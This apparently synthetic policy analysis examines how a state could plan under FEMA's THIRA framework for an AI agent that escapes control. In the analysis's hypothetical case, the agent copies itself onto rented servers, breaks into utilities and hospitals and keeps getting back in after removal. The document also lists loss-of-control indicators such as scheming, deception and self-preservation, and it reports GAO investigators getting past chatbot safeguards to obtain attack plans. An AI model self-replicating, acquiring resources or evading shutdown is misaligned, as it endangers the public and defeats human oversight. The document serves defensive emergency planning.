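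Suppose the invented state has 300 such facilities and chooses a yearly review. The target is then 300 facilities every 12 months, whether the AI agent took down every utility in the state or was never built. According to the *Matrix*, jurisdictions need a scenario from steps one and two for 26 of the 39 targets. Cybersecurity is among the 13 that don't require one.

FEMA's guidance narrows the target further. A facility passes if whoever it trusts with its cyber review, inside or outside government, has reviewed and updated the plan. FEMA says it is not asking whether the state has read the plan. It rightly describes cyber capabilities as "often challenging to measure", and reviews are easy to count. But a state could meet this target in full without being able to find or remove an intruder.

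Officials still have to name the most challenging hazard for the target in step three, so AI loss of control can appear on the form. They could also shorten the interval, for instance from 12 months to 3, on the grounds that this threat is evolving quickly. That would be worth doing, but the target would only require them to do the paperwork more often.

### What the standard figures leave out

THIRA has no standardized impact for four facts that would dominate the briefings in this incident: how many copies of the AI are running, which accounts they have accessed, which public services have stopped because the developer suspended its own services, and when the incident will end.

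A state can add them itself, because FEMA allows jurisdictions to supplement the standard figures with their own estimates, in numbers or in words. FEMA also acknowledges that standard wording may lead people to assume that anything they cannot measure in the standard way is unimportant. The table gives a draft measure for each of the four.

| Missing fact | Draft measure | What someone could verify |
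|---|---|---|
| Copies still running | Within 24 hours of an incident, obtain a list of known copies from the developer and hosting companies. Within 12 hours of each listing, obtain the host's confirmation that the copy has stopped. | That a known copy has stopped, but not that there are no others |
| Compromised accounts | Within 48 hours, reset or disable all 45,000 accounts at the utilities and the hospital group that the agent could have used. | The resets, from each organization's own records |
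| Suspended AI services | Within 8 hours of a suspension, resume essential work at 11 state offices without the service. | Each office's fallback, in advance, by switching the service off for a day |
| No known end date | Staff the response for 30 days and decide every 7 days whether to extend it. Stand down after 14 days with no known copy running and no new activity. | The staffing and the reviews, but not that the agent has gone |

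The measure for suspended AI services is the easiest to verify, and the state can do so before an emergency. It could cut off the service at all 11 offices on an ordinary workday and see which are still working by late afternoon. The test would miss dependence through contractors. A contractor's payroll software might use the same developer's model without the state knowing, and it would keep running during the test because the contractor has its own subscription. The state would have to ask its contractors. The standard figures include only a little of the harm from a suspension, since an office that pays benefits could count as an affected social service organization, but an office that translates warnings could not.

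Compromised accounts are nearly as easy to measure, provided the state counts account resets. Counting the accounts the agent has used is much harder, because logs may be incomplete or altered and, as in Anthropic's tests, an organization may not notice a break-in at all. Resetting every account the agent could have reached avoids the problem, but this would lock doctors out of their computers for part of a day when 12 hospitals are already diverting patients. None of FEMA's standard targets counts the credentials that a jurisdiction can cancel. The nearest, for Access Control and Identity Verification, counts the partner organizations whose credentials a jurisdiction is prepared to accept, even though FEMA suggests a breach of a digital network as a possible scenario for it.

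Everyone will ask how many copies are running, and the number could easily mislead them. Say the developer and the hosting companies find six copies on the first day and stop all six. By the third day they have searched harder, found 40 and stopped 31. The share stopped has fallen from 100 percent to 78 percent, though the responders know far more and have stopped about five times as many copies. Officials should therefore report copies found and copies stopped as separate figures. The state would still depend on hosting companies in other states for this information, and who could compel them to provide it is a separate problem.

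The lack of an end date also affects the standard targets. Several of FEMA's targets, including the one for Operational Coordination, end with a blank for how long the jurisdiction will maintain the effort. The invented state entered 30 days only because the blank required a number. To decide when an epidemic is over, health officials can wait until the disease's incubation period has passed without a new case. An AI agent has no incubation period, and a copy could sit idle for months, so the 14 quiet days in the draft measure are a convention. The state should note this in the entry so that no one later mistakes the figure for a finding.

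For its national targets, FEMA asked whether each task was important, relevant to many kinds of community, measurable in a meaningful way, and useful for guiding planning and operations. The measures for accounts and suspended services would probably meet all four criteria. The measure for copies would meet the measurability criterion only if FEMA limited it to known copies, and the stand-down rule would not meet that criterion.

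### How FEMA chose its national scenarios

The 2019 National THIRA is the closest federal precedent for the invented state's task, because FEMA had to plan for events the country had never experienced.

FEMA started with 55 sources, including disaster plans, computer models and private risk assessments, and worked with 43 federal offices and programs. Its first list had 59 threats and hazards. An event was included if something like it had happened before, if experts considered it a realistic threat, or if the federal government had already thought it serious enough to plan for. FEMA then imagined the worst plausible version of each and asked specialists which ones would most strain the country's capabilities. After further comments from other agencies, it settled on nine scenarios covering six threats and hazards. The public version describes seven: two earthquakes, three hurricanes, a pandemic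 and severe space weather. FEMA withheld the other two because it considered them too sensitive.

FEMA did not require any scenario to reach a minimum likelihood or frequency, explaining that many realistic and demanding scenarios have no authoritative probability. Instead, it relied on expert judgment to balance likelihood and consequences. The method therefore allows hazards with no frequency data, and AI loss of control could have been added to the first list on expert opinion alone.

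An AI loss-of-control scenario would probably have dropped out afterwards for lack of modeling data. Some of the catastrophic events on the first list had no such data for their impacts, and FEMA replaced them with similar events that did. An AI incident would have been an obvious candidate for replacement by an ordinary cyberattack. FEMA also left out technological hazards because it considered them more likely to follow from some other disaster, as when an earthquake breaks a dam. That reasoning is reasonable for dams, but the AI incidents of 2026 began in working computers when there was no other disaster.

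The lack of impact data may be easier to fix than it seems. FEMA accepted figures from government plans, verified records of past incidents, and models or databases held by recognized research institutions. For space weather, it used a solar storm scenario published by a University of Cambridge risk center in 2016, which put the affected area at the whole of the lower 48 states. For the pandemic, it used a federal influenza plan's figure of 48 million people needing outpatient care. Both figures are estimates for hypothetical events. If a university or national laboratory published a careful AI scenario with estimates of outages and diverted patients, FEMA could use it in the same way. FEMA's 2019 search covered 216 existing models and tools, so for most of the standard labels, somebody may only need to connect an AI cause to an existing outage model.

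Two other limits of the 2019 method would be more serious. FEMA counted only immediate, local effects, not national knock-on effects such as broken supply chains and shortages. It also left out continuity of government, though it said it would consider adding this. Both limits would exclude the developer's decision to suspend its service, because the suspension is a national knock-on effect and threatens the continuity of 11 state offices.

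### Adding one disaster to another

In 2017, three major hurricanes hit within a month while California was dealing with wildfires, and FEMA coordinated the deployment of more than 31,000 personnel. For the National THIRA, the agency therefore assumed that a catastrophe would strike while other disasters were under way. It represented these with a fixed set of recent disasters, which it called plausible concurrent operations: five floods from 2013 to 2016, the three hurricanes and the 2017 California fires.

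FEMA placed the real disasters on a timeline at their actual dates, gave each national scenario an imaginary date, and marked how long response and recovery would last for each. Where two overlapped, it added their impacts. A hurricane scenario set in September therefore includes more impacts from real disasters than one set in a quieter month.

The invented state could do the same. Suppose an ice storm the previous weekend had left 60,000 customers without power. Adding them to the two disrupted utilities' 400,000 customers would give 460,000 if nobody were counted twice. If half of those who lost power in the storm were also among the 400,000, the total would be 430,000, so officials would have to check addresses before adding the two figures.

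The timeline is more of a problem, because FEMA's method requires an end date for each event. The state has no end date for the AI incident, so it cannot tell whether to include the April floods in the total. The least arbitrary choice is to use the 30 days in its coordination target and include whatever falls within them. A cautious planner might repeat the calculation with 90 days to see which capabilities fall short first.

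FEMA also added the background disasters to make up for damage it thought its scenarios left out. Its earthquake models usually ignored aftershocks, and its hurricane models tended to cover a single city or state. This correction is crude even for earthquakes, and it would not supply the figures missing from an AI scenario, such as the number of compromised accounts, because past floods don't add to them.

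### One severe scenario or three graded ones

The simplest approach is to write one severe scenario and take every figure from it. FEMA chose the smallest number of scenarios that would most strain the country's capabilities, and the same reasoning applies to a state. If the invented state wrote three versions of its incident, with 40,000, 400,000 and 2 million customers without power, only the largest would set the power target, and the other two would take up staff time without changing the results.

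Planning for too mild a scenario is also dangerous. As COVID-19 was spreading, a critique in DomPrep, a publication for emergency professionals, objected that the Department of Homeland Security's pandemic influenza scenario had only 87,000 casualties when experts were talking about millions of deaths. The critique argued that it is better to err toward the worst case. Planners writing three graded scenarios would be strongly tempted to make them too mild. Readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, and nobody has the data to show that it is.

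The worst case for AI loss of control has no natural limit, whereas an earthquake planner can stop at the largest rupture the fault could produce. An AI planner could go from 2 million customers to all of them, and then to human extinction, with no change in the evidence to mark a stopping point. Each increase gives the state a larger gap to report, and a finance committee would be right to ask where the number came from. FEMA's standard for the national scenarios was a realistic worst case. For this state, 400,000 customers is easier to defend than 2 million because the utilities can say which control systems would have to fail.

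A set of scenarios is more useful if they differ in kind. In a quiet version, the agent could spend three months inside the hospital group and both utilities before anyone notices. Nobody loses power and no ambulances are diverted, but the agent has time to reach 120,000 accounts instead of 45,000, and technicians have to search three months of records. This incident is harder on the account measure, even though it would rank last by damage. A third version could keep the original figures but have five neighboring states face the same incident, leaving no outside utility crews or spare hospital beds available. The impact table would hardly change, but the state would be much less likely to meet its targets.

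FEMA's nine national scenarios offer some support for this approach. The three hurricanes are all severe, rather than ranging from small to large, and they strike Texas, Florida and Hawaii, where they cause different difficulties.

On balance, the state should take its standard targets from the single severe scenario and also write the quiet one for the measures it has added itself. The version with five neighbors works better as an exercise than as another entry. This takes more work than one scenario, but less than three times as much, because the facilities, the population and most of the percentages stay the same.

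Whichever it chooses, the scenario will age quickly. In the RAND study *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, Briggs, Foran and colleagues (2024) warned that existing ways of documenting hazards and assessing risk might not work as well as they once did, for storms, wildfires and pandemics as well as cyberattacks. States currently redo the THIRA every three years and their hazard mitigation plans every five. In slides for state emergency managers, FEMA (2024) proposed aligning the two timelines and using one risk assessment for both, which would save the invented state from writing its AI scenario twice. If the shared interval were five years, though, a description written in 2028 would have to last until 2033. The incident depends on the details most likely to be out of date by then: whether an agent can copy its own model, how many servers it could rent, and how much of the state's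 work stops when one developer suspends its service.

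## Capabilities for acting against the AI system

Most of the invented state's targets concern the incident's effects on people, such as cold homes and diverted patients. Someone also has to deal with the agent itself, and six core capabilities look relevant to that. The table gives the main part of each capability's definition in the *National Preparedness Goal* and how the capability could be used in the scenario.

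| Capability | Mission area | Official definition, shortened | Work in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Protection | Protect electronic systems, information and services "from damage, unauthorized use, and exploitation", and restore them if needed | Remove the agent from the utilities' and hospitals' networks |
| Access Control and Identity Verification | Protection | Use physical, technological and cyber measures "to control admittance to critical locations and systems" | Cancel the passwords and keys the agent could use |
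| Intelligence and Information Sharing | Prevention, Protection | Provide timely and accurate information on threats or "any other matter bearing on U.S. national or homeland security" | Pass on what the developer knows about the agent |
| Screening, Search, and Detection | Prevention, Protection | "Identify, discover, or locate threats and/or hazards" by surveillance and search | Find the copies |
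| Forensics and Attribution | Prevention | Analyze evidence and trace "terrorist acts" and their methods to a source | Establish what the agent is, who started it and whether anyone still directs it |
| Interdiction and Disruption | Prevention, Protection | "Delay, divert, intercept, halt, apprehend, or secure threats and/or hazards" | Stop the copies |

Five of these definitions, all but Forensics and Attribution, are broad enough to cover an AI agent. The accompanying targets are narrower, and many were written with a terrorist, a criminal or a weapon in mind.

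### Protecting the networks under attack

The definition of Cybersecurity does not depend on who or what is responsible for an incident. An AI agent that logs in to a utility's control system with a stolen password is using the system without authorization, whether or not a criminal sent the agent. The utility's technicians would disconnect the affected machines, block the agent's connections and look for anything it had changed.

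One of the two targets calls for procedures to detect "malicious activity" and for operations "against malicious actors". An AI agent could leave a misconfigured test without malice on anyone's part. The difference won't matter to a technician at the utility, because the traffic on her screen looks the same either way. But whoever writes the state's cyber plan could take the wording as a reason to plan only for criminals.

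Cybersecurity also does not extend beyond the system it protects. The rented servers that run the copies are undamaged, and as far as the hosting companies know, a paying customer is using them. If the hospital group blocks the agent, the copies can move to another hospital. A state would not discover this gap from FEMA's standard target, which counts only reviews of cyber plans.

Access Control and Identity Verification fits better than the others. Its one specific target calls for protocols to verify identity and to grant or deny access to places, information and networks, and it mentions neither terrorists nor criminals. In the scenario, it would cover resetting the 45,000 accounts and cancelling the keys and tokens that programs use to log in to other programs.

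Organizations can easily overlook those program accounts. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes tests in which experts from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) acted as intruders. Security staff at one organization isolated all three of the machines first compromised within 20 minutes, so the testers had to abandon their original route. The testers then started again, assuming an intruder was already inside. This time, weak identity and cloud settings gave them routes to privileged systems. Neither organization compared used a control that can restrict software accounts by location or risk. eWeek connects this to AI agents, which can rely on the same kinds of account.

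The weak point in the definition is "admittance", because a company may have given the agent access on purpose. Suppose the hospital group had deployed an AI agent to schedule operating rooms, and the agent began altering patient records instead. It would pass every identity check because its credentials are real. The hospital could cancel those credentials within minutes of noticing the problem, but detecting it is a separate task.

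### Warnings and searches

Intelligence and Information Sharing has the widest definition of the six capabilities, and it easily covers an AI agent that attacks two utilities. The capability's targets include identifying emerging threats and sharing analysis with state, local and private partners.

In the scenario, the agent copied itself on Saturday and the power failed at 5 a.m. on Tuesday. If the developer noticed on Saturday, it could have warned the utilities almost three days ahead and given them a list of the hosting companies and a description of how the agent gets into networks. The only reporting channel in the targets leads to law enforcement and is for "terrorism-related information and/or suspicious activity reports". An engineer could stretch "suspicious activity" to cover her own company's software, but she might not think to do so. Other laws determine whether she has to report.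 Somani and colleagues recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and protect employees who disclose them.

Intelligence agencies have an established method for deciding what to watch for, called indications and warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They separate an indicator, a behavior that would in theory signal loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

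- Scheming: the system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to behave.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control.
- Deception: it systematically gives people false beliefs, by misstatement or by leaving things out.
- Self-preserving behavior: it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition: it obtains permissions, data, services or human help beyond its limits.
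- Goal misgeneralization: it competently pursues an objective that worked in training but does harm in a new situation.
- Model and behavior drift: its good behavior degrades gradually over repeated rounds of deployment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven behaviors have appeared, across controlled experiments, academic research and systems in use. This doesn't mean that anyone has lost control of a system in the sense a state would plan for.

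Few of these indicators are useful to a state's own analysts. A fusion center cannot observe scheming, which shows up, if at all, in a developer's tests or in records of the model's reasoning. Unauthorized resource acquisition is the most promising indicator because hosting companies, banks and utilities each see part of it, but the analysts would still need someone to tell them that the customer renting the servers was an AI system.

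Tkeshelashvili argues in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that people would probably lose control step by step, and that the most dangerous case is one too gradual for anyone to notice in time. If she is right, the indicators are most useful well before an emergency, as a reason to update the THIRA entry. Once an emergency is under way, a duty officer can get a better indication from its effects, such as a power outage.

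Screening, Search, and Detection would cover the search for copies of the AI system. Its definition includes "systematic examinations and assessments", which could plausibly include a search of hosting companies' servers. The companies could look for accounts opened with the same payment details, for the model's files, or for heavy use of the specialized processors that large models need.

The targets concern other kinds of search. Under Prevention, they call for screening cargo, vehicles, mail, baggage and people, locating the people and networks behind a terrorist threat, and finding chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. One Protection target refers to "traditional, and emerging threats and hazards of concern", but none of the four means of detection it lists could find a program on a rented server: diagnostic laboratories, biological surveillance, detectors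 for weapons materials, and trained medical, veterinary and laboratory staff.

A state can't easily build the missing capabilities itself. Somani and colleagues found that detecting loss of control currently relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with little independent checking. Detection is even harder for models that anyone can download, because people can alter and run them unmonitored. Somani and colleagues suggested that governments and companies share more information, including on who is using large amounts of computing power. Until they do, a state can promise little more than to pass on the companies' findings quickly.

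### The terrorism limit

Under the *National Preparedness Goal*, four of the mission areas are "all-hazards by design". The exception is Prevention, whose core capabilities "are focused specifically on imminent terrorist threats", including attacks already under way.

The *Goal* defines terrorism as an act that meets three conditions. It must be dangerous to human life or potentially destructive of critical infrastructure. It must break federal or state criminal law. And it must appear to be intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect what a government does through mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.

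The agent in the scenario meets the first part, since it cut off the power in freezing weather. The second is doubtful, because criminal law generally applies to people and organizations, and nobody at the developer told the agent to break in. The third is not met in the ordinary case, because an agent that is trying to finish a task does not aim to frighten anyone. An agent that threatened another blackout unless the state stopped searching for its copies might meet the third part, since the wording is "appears to be intended", but it would be unwise to base a plan on that possibility.

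This limit affects Intelligence and Information Sharing, Screening, and Interdiction the least because they also belong to Protection, which covers "man-made or natural disasters" as well as terrorism. A state can therefore use them under Protection. Forensics and Attribution belongs only to Prevention, and its definition includes the same limit.

The state would need forensic work on the first day. Analysts would try to establish which model the agent runs on, who started it and with what instructions. Most importantly, they would try to establish whether a person is still directing it, because police would need to find that person, whereas if no one is, engineers would need to find copies of the agent. One of the four forensic targets covers the skills needed for this work, digital media and "cyber technical analysis". The other three cover physical evidence, weapons materials and biometrics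 such as fingerprints. All four are meant to help prevent terrorist acts.

The restriction is also circular. Officials need forensic work to find out whether an incident is terrorism, yet the capability covers only terrorism. In practice they would begin anyway, because on Tuesday morning they could not rule out a terrorist. If the analysts showed by Thursday that no human was behind the attack, the capability's stated purpose would no longer apply, just when the utilities most needed to know how the agent kept getting back in.

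Interdiction and Disruption has a very broad definition but narrower targets. The definition includes "halt", which is what the state wants to do. The Prevention targets cover intercepting vehicles, cargo and people linked to a terrorist threat, making weapons safe, cutting off terrorists' money and materials, and carrying out tactical operations. The Protection targets add "domestic and transnational criminal and terrorist activities" and the smuggling of weapons materials. The target on criminal activities is the closest to usable, because a break-in at a utility might count as criminal activity even if there is no criminal to charge.

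A state with a good bomb squad and a tactical police team could report strong Interdiction and Disruption capability and still be unable to stop an AI agent. The target on terrorist financing suggests one method. The agent rents its servers, so someone's account is paying for them, and if a bank froze that account, the agent's copies might stop running when the next bill came due. Switching off the servers would be faster, but that raises the separate question of who could order a hosting company to do it.

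The *Goal* is a planning document, so none of this wording prevents anyone from acting. An FBI analyst, for example, does not need authorization under it to examine a server. It does influence what states measure, exercise and pay for beforehand. A state that follows the targets closely will practice for a terrorist attack with a truck, and may find that little of that practice helps with an AI agent.

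### When a person plans the attack

The wording fits much better when a person uses AI to plan an attack. On November 18, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, released a report on covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

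The investigators also checked the chatbots' plans. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director in charge of cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that an explosive device in one of the plans would detonate. Some of the grid material was less accurate. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) lists errors including misplaced roads and high walls that would have hidden the targets from view.

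The tests are good evidence that a determined user can get past the safeguards, but weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed, because the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms.

Someone who carried out the bombing plan would fit the Prevention targets almost perfectly, because the case would involve a person with intent, a rented vehicle to intercept, explosives to detect and fingerprints to collect. The grid attack is slightly less clear because the attack in GAO's scenario was meant to cause economic harm, which is not terrorism under the *Goal* unless the attacker also wants to intimidate or coerce. The attack would still be a crime against critical infrastructure, so the Protection target for Interdiction would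 cover it.

According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Walsh thinks the results show that AI companies do not fully control their own products. Despite that wording, the test showed misuse rather than AI loss of control, because a person gave the directions at every stage. Walsh made the same distinction when he told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us".

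The difference could affect what states are asked to prepare for. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests and is about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. If new guidance follows and deals only with AI-assisted terrorism, a state could adopt it without changing any of its capabilities, and its officials might then reasonably but wrongly believe that the state was prepared for AI risks.

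### Federal arrangements for cyber incidents

The federal rules for cyber incidents avoid most of the terrorism problem. They come from Presidential Policy Directive 41, President Obama's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (July 2016). It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the infrastructure they control or the information they hold.

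That definition does not require a human attacker. The directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks. A cyber incident may also be a weakness that "could be exploited by a threat source", so a test environment with an accidental internet connection might qualify before any agent had used the connection.

In the scenario, the incident would begin on Saturday, when the agent copied the model out of the developer's systems, breaching the confidentiality of the developer's information. It would become a "significant" cyber incident once it was likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health and safety or certain other interests. It would clearly meet that threshold by Tuesday morning. The definition of a cyber incident would not cover an agent that did harm without endangering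 any computer, such as by persuading thousands of people to send it money.

Officials described the directive more narrowly than they wrote it. The Obama administration's *Fact Sheet* (2016) presents it as a response to malicious cyber activity. In the Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016), the president's homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, talks about Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, the Islamic State group and politically motivated hackers. A planner who knew only these public descriptions would conclude that the directive did not cover an AI agent that no one was directing.

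#### Who does what

The directive divides the federal response into three lines of effort, each with a lead agency:

- Threat response: the Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint investigative task force, collects evidence, attributes the incident, identifies other victims and looks for ways to disrupt the threat.
- Asset response: the Department of Homeland Security gives victims technical help and works out who else is at risk.
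- Intelligence support: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat and identifies what responders still do not know.

A federal agency that is itself a victim has a fourth job, which is to manage the effects on its own operations.

The directive does not limit attribution to terrorism, so the FBI could do the forensic work in the scenario as an ordinary part of its role, even though the matching core capability would not cover it. The directive puts the FBI in charge of threat response on the grounds that significant cyber incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign government or some other national security connection. That reason is weaker when everyone knows which American company built the agent. Investigators may also want to preserve a server as evidence while technicians want to wipe it, and the directive leaves responders to balance the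 two.

The developer's position is more awkward because the agent came from it. The directive uses "affected entities" to mean the organizations that suffer an incident. Federal responders protect their sensitive information and generally defer to them on when to notify other companies and the public. These rules are sensible for an organization that is only a victim. The developer in the scenario could claim the same treatment, since the agent took a copy of its model. If officials treated it purely as a victim, they would normally let it decide when the hospital group heard about the agent. Homeland Security's duty to identify others at risk is a reason to tell the hospital group sooner, and it isn't obvious whether that duty or the deference to the developer would prevail.

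#### The coordination group

The directive provides for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group in a significant incident. The National Security Council's senior committees or its Cyber Response Group can order one, and two or more of the agencies that normally take part in the Response Group can request one. The group forms automatically if the incident affects infrastructure that Homeland Security has identified as a place where an incident could cause a regional or national catastrophe. If Homeland Security had identified the two utilities this way, the group would form without an order or request.

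This is the federal counterpart of the Operational Coordination capability. The *Goal*'s Prevention target for that capability is again about terrorist attacks, but its Response targets apply to any incident, so the state should plan its own command structure under Response.

The group normally includes the three lead agencies and the federal agencies responsible for the affected sectors. In the scenario, the sector agencies would be the Department of Energy for the utilities and the Department of Health and Human Services for the hospitals. AI developers have no sector of their own and would presumably come under information technology, which Homeland Security handles. States and private companies "may" take part, so the invented state has no guaranteed place in the group. Its emergency manager would do well to find out in advance whom to ask for one.

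The Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) calls for the cyber group to form a combined group with whoever is managing the physical damage when an incident has both cyber and physical effects. This suits a winter blackout, because the people tracking down the AI agent need to know which substations matter most, and the people opening shelters need to know whether the power will stay on.

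The annex also has a practical rule for ending the response. The group dissolves when the agencies no longer need their special coordination procedures, or when one agency can manage what is left. Nobody has to prove that the last copy is gone. The group has no power of its own. Each agency keeps its existing authority and control of its own staff, so the group can agree on what should happen to the copies but cannot order a company to do it.

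#### Severity and the "black" level

The directive came with a six-level severity scale. According to the Associated Press, level three or above triggers the high-level federal response. Matthews's November 2026 Newsweek article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, lists the levels in the government's latest draft. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also number their warning levels for AI loss of control from 0 to 5, so officials could easily confuse the two scales.

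| Level | Federal cyber severity scale | AI loss of control warning levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White: unconfirmed or insignificant | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Green: wider consequences unlikely | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow: wider consequences possible | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Orange: measurable impact expected on areas such as public safety or the economy | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
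| 4 | Red: significant consequences expected | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Black: imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives | Controls fundamentally compromised; corrections ineffective; harm at scale |

The federal scale rates consequences the same way whether a foreign army or a faulty AI agent caused them. The warning levels mostly rate how widely a behavior has appeared. In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview, Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

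The invented incident would probably be orange or red, though the cold could justify black. Its warning level is harder to settle. A single incident suggests level 2, but this one has caused measurable harm and the copies have survived an attempt to cut them off, which suggests 4 or 5. Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 are also hard to classify, because they began in controlled tests, which would put them at level 1, yet they reached real organizations. A state should use the federal scale during an emergency, because its officials can apply it without knowing anything about the model. The warning levels are more useful for deciding, when there is no emergency, whether to plan for the hazard at all.

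The annex also ordered Homeland Security to write a national plan for cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure. The first National Cyber Incident Response Plan appeared in 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took public comments until February 14, 2025. Matthews, writing in November 2026, describes the draft and mentions no final version, so the 2016 plan is apparently still in force. The draft keeps the coordination group and the FBI's role, and it names CISA as the agency that helps victims. Since the plan has to be consistent with the directive, it should also cover incidents without a human attacker.

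Matthews describes a general draft plan that covers major incidents up to and including a "black" attack, although Newsweek's headline suggests a special plan for that level. His article followed a run of cyber incidents and technical failures that had disrupted flights, banks and government offices. Officials said they had no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. An AI loss of control could well begin in a week like that, as an unexplained outage among several others. Matthews also cites 2022 guidance in which CISA warned that the first two days after a cyberattack can bring confusion, failed communications and lost forensic evidence.

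### Guidance written for AI

Two federal documents from 2025 deal with AI incidents more directly. In January, CISA published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, named after the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies. The playbook explains how AI developers, suppliers and users can share information with CISA about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems. Its checklists of what to report would save time for a developer that had just discovered its AI agent had escaped.

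However, sharing under the playbook is voluntary, and the playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data. It applies less well to an AI agent that breaks into someone else's network. The playbook is a guide to sharing information, so it does not cover how to stop the agent.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* followed in July 2025. Its section on federal capacity for AI incident response starts from the possibility that AI systems fail and disrupt critical services, with or without an attacker. It recommends building AI into the standards, methods and equipment of existing incident response teams, an effort that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help lead. It also recommends revising CISA's response playbooks so that an agency's head of information security consults its chief AI officer and the Center.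 Separately, the plan recommends a center, led by Homeland Security, where critical infrastructure sectors would share information on AI security threats.

These recommendations usefully improve what responders know, but they do not give any agency power over a developer or a hosting company. A state could copy the one about consultation immediately by adding its own AI specialist to the cyber team's call list.

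Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which treats loss of control as a possible incident for the Department of Energy to evaluate. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system acting contrary to human instructions or undermining attempts to shut it down.

### How far ordinary cyber defenses go

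There is a good case for handling AI loss of control simply as a cyber incident. The real break-ins of 2026 all happened over computer networks, and the directive's definition covers them. States already have cyber plans, trained staff and contacts at the FBI and CISA. Many ordinary measures, such as cancelling a password, also work against an AI agent as well as they do against a human intruder. In CISA's tests, the staff who isolated three machines in 20 minutes did not need to identify the attacker first.

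Somani and colleagues call firewalls, malware detection and the monitoring of individual machines "essential", but add that these "may be insufficient" to contain an AI system. They worry that a system could gain control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, after which containment might fail. They think reliable containment will require advances in technical AI safety.

In the scenario, the hospital group could make no mistakes and still face the same agent on Wednesday from a different server. Malware detection may not help much, because an agent can do a lot of damage with stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the network. Walsh's remedy for AI in cyberattacks is to "use agentic AI to fight agentic AI". That might match the agent's speed, but the state would then have to supervise a second autonomous system during an emergency.

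The evidence does not yet show how often ordinary defenses would fail. Somani and colleagues, writing in July 2025, were making a judgment about more capable systems. The incidents that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disclosed a year later were not a hard test of containment. However, Anthropic took months to notice its earliest incidents, which supports the worry about an agent that has time to collect resources.

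A state should begin by treating the kind of incident it should plan for as a cyber incident. Existing rules would then bring in the FBI, CISA and possibly a coordination group on the first morning. The main danger is that the cyber team closes the case once the utilities' and hospitals' networks are clean, as it might after an ordinary break-in, while copies of the AI system are still running elsewhere. The state's cyber plan should therefore have the team call the developer at the start, ask the hosting companies about copies every day, and keep the incident open until the developer and the hosting companies have answered.

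## Capabilities for dealing with the consequences

While technicians look for copies of the agent, a million people in the invented state are losing heat and 12 hospitals are turning ambulances away. Emergency managers have dealt with both problems after storms, and the obvious plan is to respond the same way.

### The all-hazards argument

The case for that plan has three premises:

1. What people need after an incident depends on what has stopped working, not on why it stopped.
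2. The Response and Recovery capabilities are ways of meeting those needs.
3. States already build these capabilities for storms and earthquakes at least as large as any AI incident they can reasonably plan for.

If all three are true, a state needs no separate AI plan for shelters, generators or hospital beds. The *National Preparedness Goal* takes the same approach, and its definition of "all hazard" includes cyber incidents as well as natural disasters, pandemics and industrial accidents. But the argument is stronger for some capabilities than for others.

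The framework works best for Mass Care Services. The 20,000 people who need shelter will need the same cots and hot meals whether ice or software cut off their heat. The only difference is timing, because after an ice storm, a shelter manager can start sending people home when the power comes back. In this incident, the agent may cut the power again the next night, so she should keep the beds until the power has stayed on for a couple of days.

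Most of Public Health, Healthcare, and Emergency Medical Services also works. Dispatchers send ambulances to other hospitals, and doctors write their notes on paper. The targets for treating casualties and winding down extra medical staff apply as written. But once the records system is running again, the hospital group would have to compare the records with backups before doctors relied on them. Unlike a power failure, an agent with access to the records might have changed details such as a patient's allergies. None of the capability's targets mentions this comparison.

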